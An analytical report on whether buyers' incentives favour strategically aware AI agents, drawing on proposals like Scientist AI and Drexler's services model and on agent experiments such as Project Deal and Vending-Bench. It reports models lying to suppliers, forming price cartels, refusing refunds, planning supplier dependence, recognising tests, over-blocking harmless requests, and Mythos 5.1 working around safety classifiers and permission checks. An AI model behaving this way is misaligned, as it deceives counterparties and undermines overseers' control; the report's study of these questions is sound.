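Some researchers want to build AI systems that are not agents. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty. Bengio's group hoped the system could speed up research and serve as a guardrail for agents, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance were too high.

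In this report's terms, this would be a narrowed model that has knowledge but no goals or plans of action. It might estimate that a foundry has a 70% chance of accepting a three-year contract, and fully understand why, but the manufacturer would still have to decide what to offer.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a broader proposal the same year in *Keep the Future Human*. He argued against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A "tool AI" could have some of these properties but not all three. A very capable but specialised agent could therefore count as a tool, even if it planned with a good understanding of power within its field.

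Donors fund both efforts. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop his approach, with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Aguirre's Future of Life Institute. The institute also depends on donations and doesn't sell AI systems. This funding shows that donors want an alternative to agents, but the Incentives premise is about what customers want.

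Tool AI in Aguirre's wide sense, which includes ordinary price predictors, has plenty of customers, but many of them never had the option of using a good agent instead. Aguirre wants limits on computing power and stricter liability, which suggests that he doesn't expect demand alone to hold developers back. The guardrail version of Scientist AI might find customers more easily, but they would be companies that also run agents, so it would sell alongside the systems it was meant to replace.

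### The modular chief executive

Carlsmith's automated chief executive, which combines a separate plan generator, earnings predictor and legality module, is a hard test for the services model because a chief executive's work is among the most strategic in business. He adds that the combined system's strategic awareness is intentional, since its designers built it to plan.

Suppose the manufacturer builds a version for castings. The generator proposes supporting a second foundry at a small loss for a year, and the predictor forecasts that this will raise earnings the year after. To get the forecast right for the right reasons, the predictor has to represent how the first foundry will respond when it loses its hold over the manufacturer. The predictor therefore contains a good deal of knowledge about power, but it isn't strategically aware by Carlsmith's definition because it doesn't plan.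 The generator produces the plans, but it needs no model of why they work.

The combined system selects the plan because of how it will affect the foundry's leverage, so the whole is strategically aware even if neither part is. If the manufacturer swapped in a predictor that used only past prices, the system would lose that awareness and also its reason to choose the plan. At least for decisions like this one, dividing the work among modules doesn't remove the need for strategic understanding.

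The buyer may still gain from the division. Drexler points out that developers can test components separately, reuse the reliable ones, compare proposals from independent systems and use one system to look for flaws in another's work. The manufacturer could test its legality module on contracts its lawyers have already judged. It could also buy generators from two vendors and check whether their outputs agree. A cautious buyer might pay for these improvements in reliability and control, though neither Drexler nor Carlsmith estimates how much.

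A person could also take over one of the steps, but Carlsmith notes that a person whose step doesn't meaningfully constrain the others might as well be another machine. Critics of the services model have compared such a person to a board of directors watching a chief executive run the company. This comparison only partly damages the model, because boards do sometimes overrule or dismiss chief executives. According to Shah's summary, which is more optimistic about deployed applications, firms have an economic reason to keep people involved in them because human involvement leads to better behaviour.

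Critics of the model also argue that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. A defender can reply that the coordinating service might itself consist of bounded services. Who is right then depends on how well real tasks divide into parts. Routine ordering divides easily, but a negotiation in which each answer changes what to ask next probably divides less well. Strategic awareness would also be most valuable in such a negotiation.

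Bounded parts may still produce an unbounded plan. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a planning service's bounds would stop it from proposing a cure for cancer that involved deceiving people or even causing human extinction. Shah replied that the harmful subgoals would belong to the plan, not to the service that wrote it. He thought this would make them easier to find and fix, but admitted that he couldn't really say why. Dai accepted that a person could read such a plan and reject it, but worried that somebody in a hurry would remove the human-readable stage and have the service write plans directly for other machines.

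The manufacturer could do the same. As long as the manager reads the plan to support a second foundry, she can reject it. If the company skips her review to save a day, its services together become very close to the free purchasing agent, even though nobody bought an agent. Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also thinks somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, but he attributes this to a widespread desire to realise the dream of AGI rather than to customers' needs.

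## The view that strategic awareness comes with general models, whether or not buyers want it

Buyers may get strategic knowledge without asking for it, much as a set of bounded services can end up close to an agent that nobody ordered. They want competent work at a low price, and the cheapest source may be a general model trained on a vast amount of human writing. People constantly write about power, so the model has learned about monopolists, strikes, hostile takeovers and, by now, AI systems being switched off. If the pump manufacturer rents such a model to rank quotes, that knowledge comes with the model.

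This view could be true even if buyers don't value an understanding of leverage, or prefer modest tools. It uses "incentive" in Carlsmith's wide sense, in which there is an incentive to build flammable tables if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the only or most efficient kind to build.

### Carlsmith's two further arguments

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, but he also gives two arguments that strategic awareness may come with general models whether or not buyers want it. The first is that developers can automate tasks one by one only where they have many examples to train on, and he suspects that most useful tasks lack them. Nobody has a million recorded cases of running a company well or designing a good railway system. It may therefore be more efficient to build a system that learns new tasks from very little data. Carlsmith imagines developers training agents in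 environments full of other agents until they have a broad picture of how the world works, then fine-tuning them (training them a little further) for a particular job. A purchasing system made this way would be strategically aware before it was trained on purchasing.

Language-model developers mostly began with text prediction instead, though Carlsmith thought the training of GPT-3 suggested a similar pattern. He also wrote that training on large amounts of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation, and this has held up well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet among their training data and gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Training data like this very probably includes text about the company that made the models, its competitors and the public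 argument over how to control AI.

Carlsmith also argues that planning and awareness may arise as by-products. Developers who optimise a system hard for a task that doesn't look like acting, such as predicting text, might produce internal planning without expecting it, and might not be able to tell that they had. He links this to his argument from usefulness, because optimisation should often produce planning and broad models of the world if they really are so powerful. A system might also infer something strategically important from seemingly harmless information. It might guess, for instance, that a foundry offering new discounts for early payment is short of cash.

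There is some evidence that general models develop a kind of awareness that customers did not ask for. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, so the trait is a problem for the seller too. But the trait concerns a model's knowledge of its own situation and is poor evidence that it plans to gain power.

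General training supplies the knowledge that strategic awareness needs almost automatically, but the case for planning as a by-product is much more speculative.

Planning could remain a separate product even if the claims about general models are right. Most of the computing behind the chatbots of early 2023 went into predicting text from a fixed collection, and comparatively little further training then turned the predictor into an assistant. If prediction on fixed data remains the most efficient way to turn computing into intelligence, large passive models will provide most of the intelligence and agents will be thin layers on top, useful for some jobs and unnecessary for others. Tools and agents would then specialise more than they compete. The manufacturer could ask the passive model what a foundry is likely to accept, without buying the agent.

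This is a good answer to the claim that general models must be agents, but a weaker answer to the economic worry. Once somebody has paid for the predictor, adding the thin layer that turns it into an agent costs little by comparison, so even a small benefit justifies it. Developers have also put much more effort since 2023 into training models to use tools and finish long tasks, so the predictor and the layer are less separate than they were.

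### One large cost or many smaller ones

Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence* shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and critics have since objected that it left out foundation models, which one developer trains once on broad material and many others then adapt. When training was cheap, it made more sense to picture an economy without such models, in which developers train a new model for every task, beginning with the tasks that are cheapest to automate.

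Suppose a capable model for a single task costs $5 million to train from scratch. A general model costs $1 billion, plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task. (These figures are invented.) For *n* tasks, the general route is cheaper when

1,000 + 0.1*n* < 5*n*, in millions of dollars,

which is true from about 204 tasks upwards. At 100 tasks, separate models cost $500 million and the general route about twice that. At 1,000 tasks, separate models cost $5 billion and the general route $1.1 billion. Each further task adds only $100,000, so a developer that has paid the large cost has every reason to look for more uses.

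Few firms can afford to train a general model, so most specialised products will be built on a handful of them and will inherit their knowledge and faults. This does change Drexler's picture, but it weakens his argument less than it might seem to. He defined a service by its bounded task, not by limited knowledge, so a translation service that runs on a foundation model still counts as one. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped that AI services would know little beyond their tasks.

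However, a large model uses more computation than a small one for each answer, so a buyer with enough work may save money by using a small specialist model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper from Nvidia, makes this case at length. According to the paper, running a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

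The pump manufacturer can work out whether that saving is worth having. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Assume that

- a foundry's quote and the instructions come to 3,000 tokens, and the model's answer to 500, so that each quote costs $0.024 + $0.020 = $0.044;
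- a small model does the same work equally well for $0.002 a quote;
- fine-tuning an existing small model costs $50,000, mostly for staff, data and testing, and training one from scratch costs $2 million.

Either small model saves $0.042 a quote, and dividing the fixed cost by that saving gives the break-even point:

| | Fine-tuned small model | Small model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $50,000 | $2 million |
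| Quotes needed to break even | 1.2 million | 48 million |
| Manufacturer with 20,000 quotes a year | 60 years | 2,400 years |
| Insurer with 10 million similar documents a year | 6 weeks | 4.8 years |

The manufacturer should rent the frontier model, since the small one would save it only $840 a year. The insurer should switch to a small model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it. Hardly anyone in this calculation has a financial reason to train a model from scratch, which would give a buyer the most control over what the model knows.

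The assumptions favour the small model in one respect, because they compare it with a frontier model, which ranking quotes probably doesn't need. With a cheaper general model at one cent a quote, the fine-tuned specialist would need more than 6 million quotes to pay for itself. The break-even point also changes with prices. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives $10 and $50 as the prices for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, which put the break-even point at about 940,000 quotes. The November price cut raised that number by about a quarter. These figures show only that a buyer who is indifferent to strategic awareness will usually end up with a model that has the knowledge. They don't measure demand for strategic awareness.

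### What specialisation takes away

Specialising a model may remove its strategic knowledge, or it may only add a skill. In 2023 Bloomberg trained its own model, BloombergGPT, on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't built for finance, then did better on several public tests of financial language. BloombergGPT had not been narrowed to exclude strategic knowledge, since nearly half its training text was general and the rest described companies competing with one another. People usually cite the comparison as a defeat for specialisation, but it didn't test a model without strategic knowledge.

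Something similar happened in legal software, where Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained on case law. In 2025 Harvey reported that several newer general models outperformed its original system on its own legal benchmark, and it began to offer models from Anthropic and Google as well. The custom model had added case law to a general base model. Nobody had removed the base model's knowledge of negotiation, and law firms probably wouldn't have wanted them to.

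Small models for agents are a more serious test, since a model with a tenth of the parameters can't hold everything a large one knows. The Nvidia paper argues that an agent typically uses a small part of a general model's skills, because its designers have hemmed the model in with prompts and fixed formats. It proposes to

1. record the calls an agent makes to its large model;
2. remove confidential data and group the calls into recurring tasks;
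3. pick a small model for each task and fine-tune it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples;
4. repeat this as usage changes.

A customer-service department could use this procedure to get one small model that sorts complaints and another that drafts refunds. Both would be cheaper than the large model, and their output format would be more predictable. Neither task requires an understanding of why a customer might threaten to go to the press, but either model might still have it, because the procedure starts from small models that have already had broad training.

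Fine-tuning is a poor way to remove such knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, and that a little further training can restore abilities that seemed lost. A model fine-tuned to do only one task may therefore still know a good deal about other subjects.

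The system around a small model may supply what the model lacks. The Nvidia paper describes two designs, one in which a large model directs the work and small ones carry out pieces of it, and another in which ordinary code does the directing. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models as the default but would keep large ones for the hardest cases, such as reasoning in many steps or judgements that need nuance. For castings, either proposal that includes a large model would send thousands of routine quotes to the small models and the scarce-capacity negotiation to the large one. The small models would then handle nearly all the volume, but not the task that brings power.

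The Nvidia paper also admits that the economics may not favour small models, and calls the question undecided. A provider of one general model can keep its machines busy with requests from many customers, while a firm running its own specialist model pays for idle hardware and the staff to maintain it. The paper grants that most agents run on large general models, and deployers mostly leave those models untuned. It attributes this partly to sunk investment and habit. That may be right, but the break-even figures suggest that many smaller buyers would make the same choice without either.

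Driving is the best example of valuable work that a system can do without strategic awareness. Carlsmith judged in 2021 that self-driving cars lacked it, but general models have since reached this field too. In 2024 researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, built an experimental driving model called EMMA on Google's Gemini, partly so that it could use general knowledge in unusual road situations. Such a model might enable a car to recognize a picket line and explain why strikers stand in front of a factory gate. The car would still have little reason to use that knowledge in planning, since its job is to get past the gate without hitting anyone.

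### Filtering the training data

If fine-tuning doesn't remove knowledge, a developer can try to keep it out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* is a careful attempt to do this for biology that could help somebody make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues first checked every training document against a list of suspicious terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were over 90% of the total. They then used a small language model, which they had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to identify which of the remaining documents were really about the dangerous material.

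They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter skipped the second check and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used both checks in the final phase and removed about 5% of documents there, which were replaced with acceptable scientific documents.

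The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still substantially resisted relearning the material when an attacker trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

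The models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined this with further training. The study was also limited to models that were small by current standards and weren't trained to work as chatbots or agents.

O'Brien and colleagues write that their filtering method can be applied to other subjects, but knowledge of power would be much harder to filter out than knowledge of pathogens. Dangerous virology has its own vocabulary, and most of it sits in documents that few customers need. Knowledge of power is spread through history, news, novels, contract law and office email, often without any distinctive words. No word list would catch the leverage described in "If they lose us, they lose the night shift." A filter strict enough to catch it would also remove much of what a purchasing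 department is paying for, such as an understanding of why suppliers miss deadlines or pad their prices.

The finding about search tools is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants a purchasing model that doesn't understand leverage. The manufacturer has to give its model quotes, delivery records and letters from foundries, which show who depends on whom. A model that can reason about these documents may rebuild the missing knowledge as it works, as Carlsmith feared. The same problem doesn't arise with virology, because nobody in ordinary commerce needs to give the model a paper on pathogens.

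A developer might do better to filter out only documents about how companies train, test and shut down AI models. These documents are more distinctive, and a buyer of castings would not need a model trained on them. Removing them might leave a model with knowledge of foundries but little knowledge of itself. This would remove only part of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, though perhaps the part that worries him most, and the biology results don't show how well the filtering would work.

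The cost of filtering is 1% only if the developer sells the filtered model to everybody. If some customers want the knowledge and others don't, filtering happens too early for one model to serve both, and the developer has to pay for a second training run. In the earlier example, that could cost another billion dollars for a product whose buyers mostly don't mind the model having the knowledge.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

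Anthropic serves customers with different permissions more cheaply, by putting different safeguards on one model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), only customers in its trusted access programmes can use Mythos directly. The 5.2 versions are set up the same way.

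When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of the first pair, put such interruptions at under 5% of sessions on average and conceded that some of the blocked requests were harmless. The September version was meant partly to address customers' complaints about safeguards, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

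In the terms used here, Fable is a narrowed deployment. Its limits concern biology and hacking, so the manufacturer would get the same understanding of suppliers and rivals from Fable as from Mythos. Customers' impatience with the blocks is some evidence that they dislike losing capability they have paid for, but it doesn't show whether they value strategic awareness. The price doesn't show this either. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and vets customers to decide who gets Mythos, so what customers pay doesn't show how much they value its wider permissions.

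A developer can also combine the two sets of safeguards with a fixed workflow. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for people to review, runs on Mythos and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, including those who couldn't get Mythos directly. Anthropic confines the more permissive version to one job and sells the resulting product widely. A supplier of purchasing software could likewise take a model that negotiates very well and let it only rank quotes.

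Such arrangements cost far less than a second training run, and a seller can relax them in an afternoon, but they depend on the model staying within its limits. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic found that it did so to finish the user's task, not for any purpose of its own. A manufacturer that wanted only ranked quotes therefore runs the risk that the model will use an ability it was told not to use, which it would avoid with a model that lacked the ability.

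## Whether strategic ability earns the buyer more

A buyer whose general model comes with strategic knowledge still has to decide whether to let the model use it. The pump manufacturer can limit its frontier model to ranking quotes, or accept the extra cost and risk of letting it bargain with the foundries. Several experiments since 2025 have measured the dollar earnings of more capable agents. None varied strategic awareness alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about the Incentives premise.

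### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the company ran among 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person then got an agent with its own instructions and a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could step in. Afterwards the volunteers exchanged the goods in person.

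Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

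Opus agents did better than Haiku agents on most objective measures:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the second result falls just short.)

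The median item cost $12, so the better agent was worth about a fifth of a typical price to its user, whether buying or selling. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities. But customers would also pay for an agent that finds keener buyers.

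Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mostly because they set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one that was asked to play a down-on-his-luck cowboy did so in every message.

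The gap between Opus and Haiku in these results measures general capability, not just strategic skill. Opus may have written more attractive listings, kept better track of a dozen conversations, or estimated the value of a used bike more accurately. Both models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about bargaining. To isolate strategic awareness, somebody would have to run the same model twice, once with the freedom to plan around the other side's alternatives and once without it, and compare the prices. The instructions to be aggressive don't isolate it, since a negotiator can be aggressive without knowing who needs the deal more.

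The market also offered few opportunities to use strategic awareness. Colleagues traded ping-pong balls and Halloween decorations for a week, and no agent could gain much by making another depend on it.

### Who pays for the better price

A higher price for the seller is a higher price for the buyer, so most of what Opus won in price came from the person on the other side. The estimates in the table make this easy to see. Suppose the two price effects simply add up, and take a deal between two Haiku agents as the starting point. The price then changes as follows:

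- Opus sells to Haiku: +$2.68
- Haiku sells to Opus: −$2.45
- Opus sells to Opus: +$2.68 − $2.45 = +$0.23

In the real market, the average participant took part in 5.4 deals. Somebody who upgraded alone would have gained about $14 over the week, and so had reason to pay nearly that much for the upgrade. If everybody had upgraded, prices would have returned almost exactly to where they started, and all 69 people would have been paying for the larger model. Each person would still have had an incentive to upgrade to avoid being the only one left with Haiku, but that incentive reflects a need to keep up with other people more than it reflects value created.

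The additional deals could be different, because a trade can benefit both sides. If a woman sells a snowboard she never uses to somebody who wants one, both are better off, and an agent that finds such matches increases the total benefit. However, an Opus agent in a mixed market may only have reached the snowboard before a Haiku agent did. The totals don't show that better agents produced more trade overall. There were 782 deals across the four markets. The real market, where everybody had Opus, had 186, while the other three, one of which was also all-Opus, averaged about 199.

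Controlled studies of bargaining between agents have found broadly similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models negotiated over consumer products as buyers and sellers. Some models got significantly better deals for their users than others did, and some lost their users money by overspending or accepting unreasonable terms. Anthropic considers its own results similar, but notes some tension between them and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's characteristics and the way they prompted their agents did affect how well the agents performed.

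*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) separates the two kinds of gain more clearly. It describes a competition, organised by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better overall, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, meaning getting a larger share of what was being negotiated. The competition tested behaviour and instructions, and again didn't test whether the agents represented power.

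Strategic understanding can help with both kinds of gain. Suppose a foundry would save $60,000 a year if it could count on steady orders, because it could stop paying for idle furnaces. An agent that works this out can offer a three-year commitment and split the saving evenly, so both firms gain. An agent that invents a rival quote to force the price down by $30,000 earns the manufacturer the same amount, but entirely at the foundry's expense. The manufacturer's accounts would look the same with either agent, at least until the foundry discovered the deception.

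### Losses that nobody notices

Project Deal is best known for its finding that people with the weaker agent didn't notice. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold. Seventeen preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. Participants rated their satisfaction with individual deals only slightly higher with Opus, and their fairness ratings were practically identical, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

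Saying that participants "didn't notice" slightly overstates the result. A split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345), but it is in the right direction, and with so few people only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant. Participants may have had a faint sense that one agent was better, but certainly not a strong one.

This matters for demand because customers pay for differences they can see or have some reason to believe in. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for an agent like this, 46% said yes. That is promising for agent services in general, but the participants were volunteers at an AI company who had just enjoyed using an agent, and they didn't have to name a price. The answer also doesn't show that anyone would pay more for Opus than for Haiku. If customers can't tell the two apart, a seller can charge a premium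 only on its reputation, and a rival with a worse agent can make the same promises.

Companies are better placed than individuals, since they can compare agents on many purchases. How many they need depends on how noisy prices are. Suppose one agent gets castings 2% cheaper than another, and prices vary by about 10% for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. By the usual formula, a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

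2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 2)² ≈ 390 purchases with each agent.

The pump manufacturer could run such a test on its purchases of bolts and cardboard within a few months, but not on the single negotiation that decides who gets a foundry's scarce capacity. If the agent secures the capacity, nobody knows whether the purchasing manager would have secured it too, perhaps on better terms. So the manufacturer gets the least evidence of the agent's worth in the kind of deal where strategic awareness should help most. It might still pay a great deal for the agent, as companies do for consultants and investment bankers whose contribution is just as hard to measure, but it would have to rely on trust or on the agent's record elsewhere.

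### A year with a vending machine

Tests that run for a simulated year can provide part of that record. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but even the best models had runs in which they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then fell into a loop from which they rarely recovered. Petersson points out that the test also measures the ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. In that respect, it is closer to Carlsmith's concern than a week of trading household goods is.

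The current version, *Vending-Bench 2* from the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, honest ones may go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version where several models run machines at the same location and may write to, trade with or pay one another.

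Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how several recent models behaved and what they earned. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest balance so far, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on a later post by Andon Labs.

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
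| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Ordered timidly, suspected a test |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

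More capable models have clearly become better at this. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the best balance has since doubled. The evidence that ruthlessness earns more is much weaker. Astra earned more than every model in the table that lied, and Opus 5.5 earned the least of all seven despite its inventive use of false quotes. These few models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that lying reduces earnings.

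Individual lies did sometimes save money. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, the price it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents a can at that supplier's expense. A model needs some idea of what a supplier believes and fears to invent a useful quote, but it doesn't need to represent what lasting control over the supplier would bring.

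A plan by an earlier model is a much clearer case of strategic awareness. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning about a competitor it intended to supply while running a simulated vending business. It saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan relies on an understanding of what power over someone else would lead to. In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The company suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents more in general. A single plan can't show how much such plans earn, but it shows that a profit target and a general model may be enough to produce them without any request from the customer.

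The Arena gives some idea of whether such tactics beat rivals. In a July round, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. A cartel's organiser might be expected to come a close second, because higher prices also help the competitors that agree to them, and a competitor that quietly undercuts the agreed prices gains even more. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Their combined total was $26,554, compared with $34,200 when each ran a machine alone. Much of what a better agent earns against rivals therefore probably comes from taking a larger share of the same customers.

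Andon Labs attributes high scores to two ordinary habits. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get low prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. A purchasing workflow that compares enough suppliers could find better ones without any strategic awareness. There may still be much more to earn, however. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times what Gemini 4 Carbon made. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from bargaining and alliances rather than from stocking the right drinks.

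The customer also has to pay for computing, which cost $104 a run for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, well within the leaderboard's margin of error of about $1,074 on Astra's score alone. A vending company would have little reason to choose Astra unless its businesses were large enough for a small percentage advantage to cover the higher price.

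### Knowing too much about the test

Knowing whom to trust is valuable in this simulation. GPT-5.1 did poorly largely because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid one that had already gone out of business. Fable 5.2 was too suspicious. It recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. 新智元 adds that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs does include dishonest suppliers, but it finished twelfth, which Andon Labs attributes only in part to this caution.

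A model's awareness that it is being tested is part of its knowledge of its own situation. Anthropic has tried to measure this awareness by having an investigator look for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong signs of this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The Fable versions of the Mythos models share their weights, so these shares can be compared with the vending balances, which were $11,182, $5,422, $9,235 and $9,628 in the same order. Four models can't establish much, but there is no sign that this awareness earns money. If it doesn't, buyers have no reason to pay for it, and a company whose agent thinks its suppliers are fictional has a reason to want less of it.

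### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let agents run small shops in offices. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company would not hire it. In the second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London.

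Anthropic had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from newer models. Claudius got software to track customers and orders, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes. They narrow the deployment, in this report's terms, and seem to have raised profits.

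Adding strategic direction was much less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It also granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

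This evidence concerns competence and susceptibility to manipulation in models from 2025, and newer ones might do better. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also took over a shop, where the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ran through their $1,000. Anthropic traces many of its agents' problems to training that makes them helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Such an agent may understand leverage but lacks a firm tendency to use it on the owner's behalf, which a buyer who pays for strategic awareness would also need.

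### Raising prices without a picture of the world

Carlsmith's argument from usefulness relies partly on the idea that a system does better among other agents if it understands what they want and how it could influence them. Some of the best evidence against this comes from research on pricing algorithms, where very simple programs can learn to profit from a rival's reactions.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and choose among 15 prices in every round. Each firm leaves the choice to a learning program, which knows only what both firms charged in the previous round. For each of the 15 × 15 possible pairs of previous prices and each of its own 15 next moves, the program stores a number, *Q*, that estimates how much profit the move will bring in the long run. That makes 3,375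 numbers. After every round it updates one of them:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit this round + δ × best *Q* available next round)

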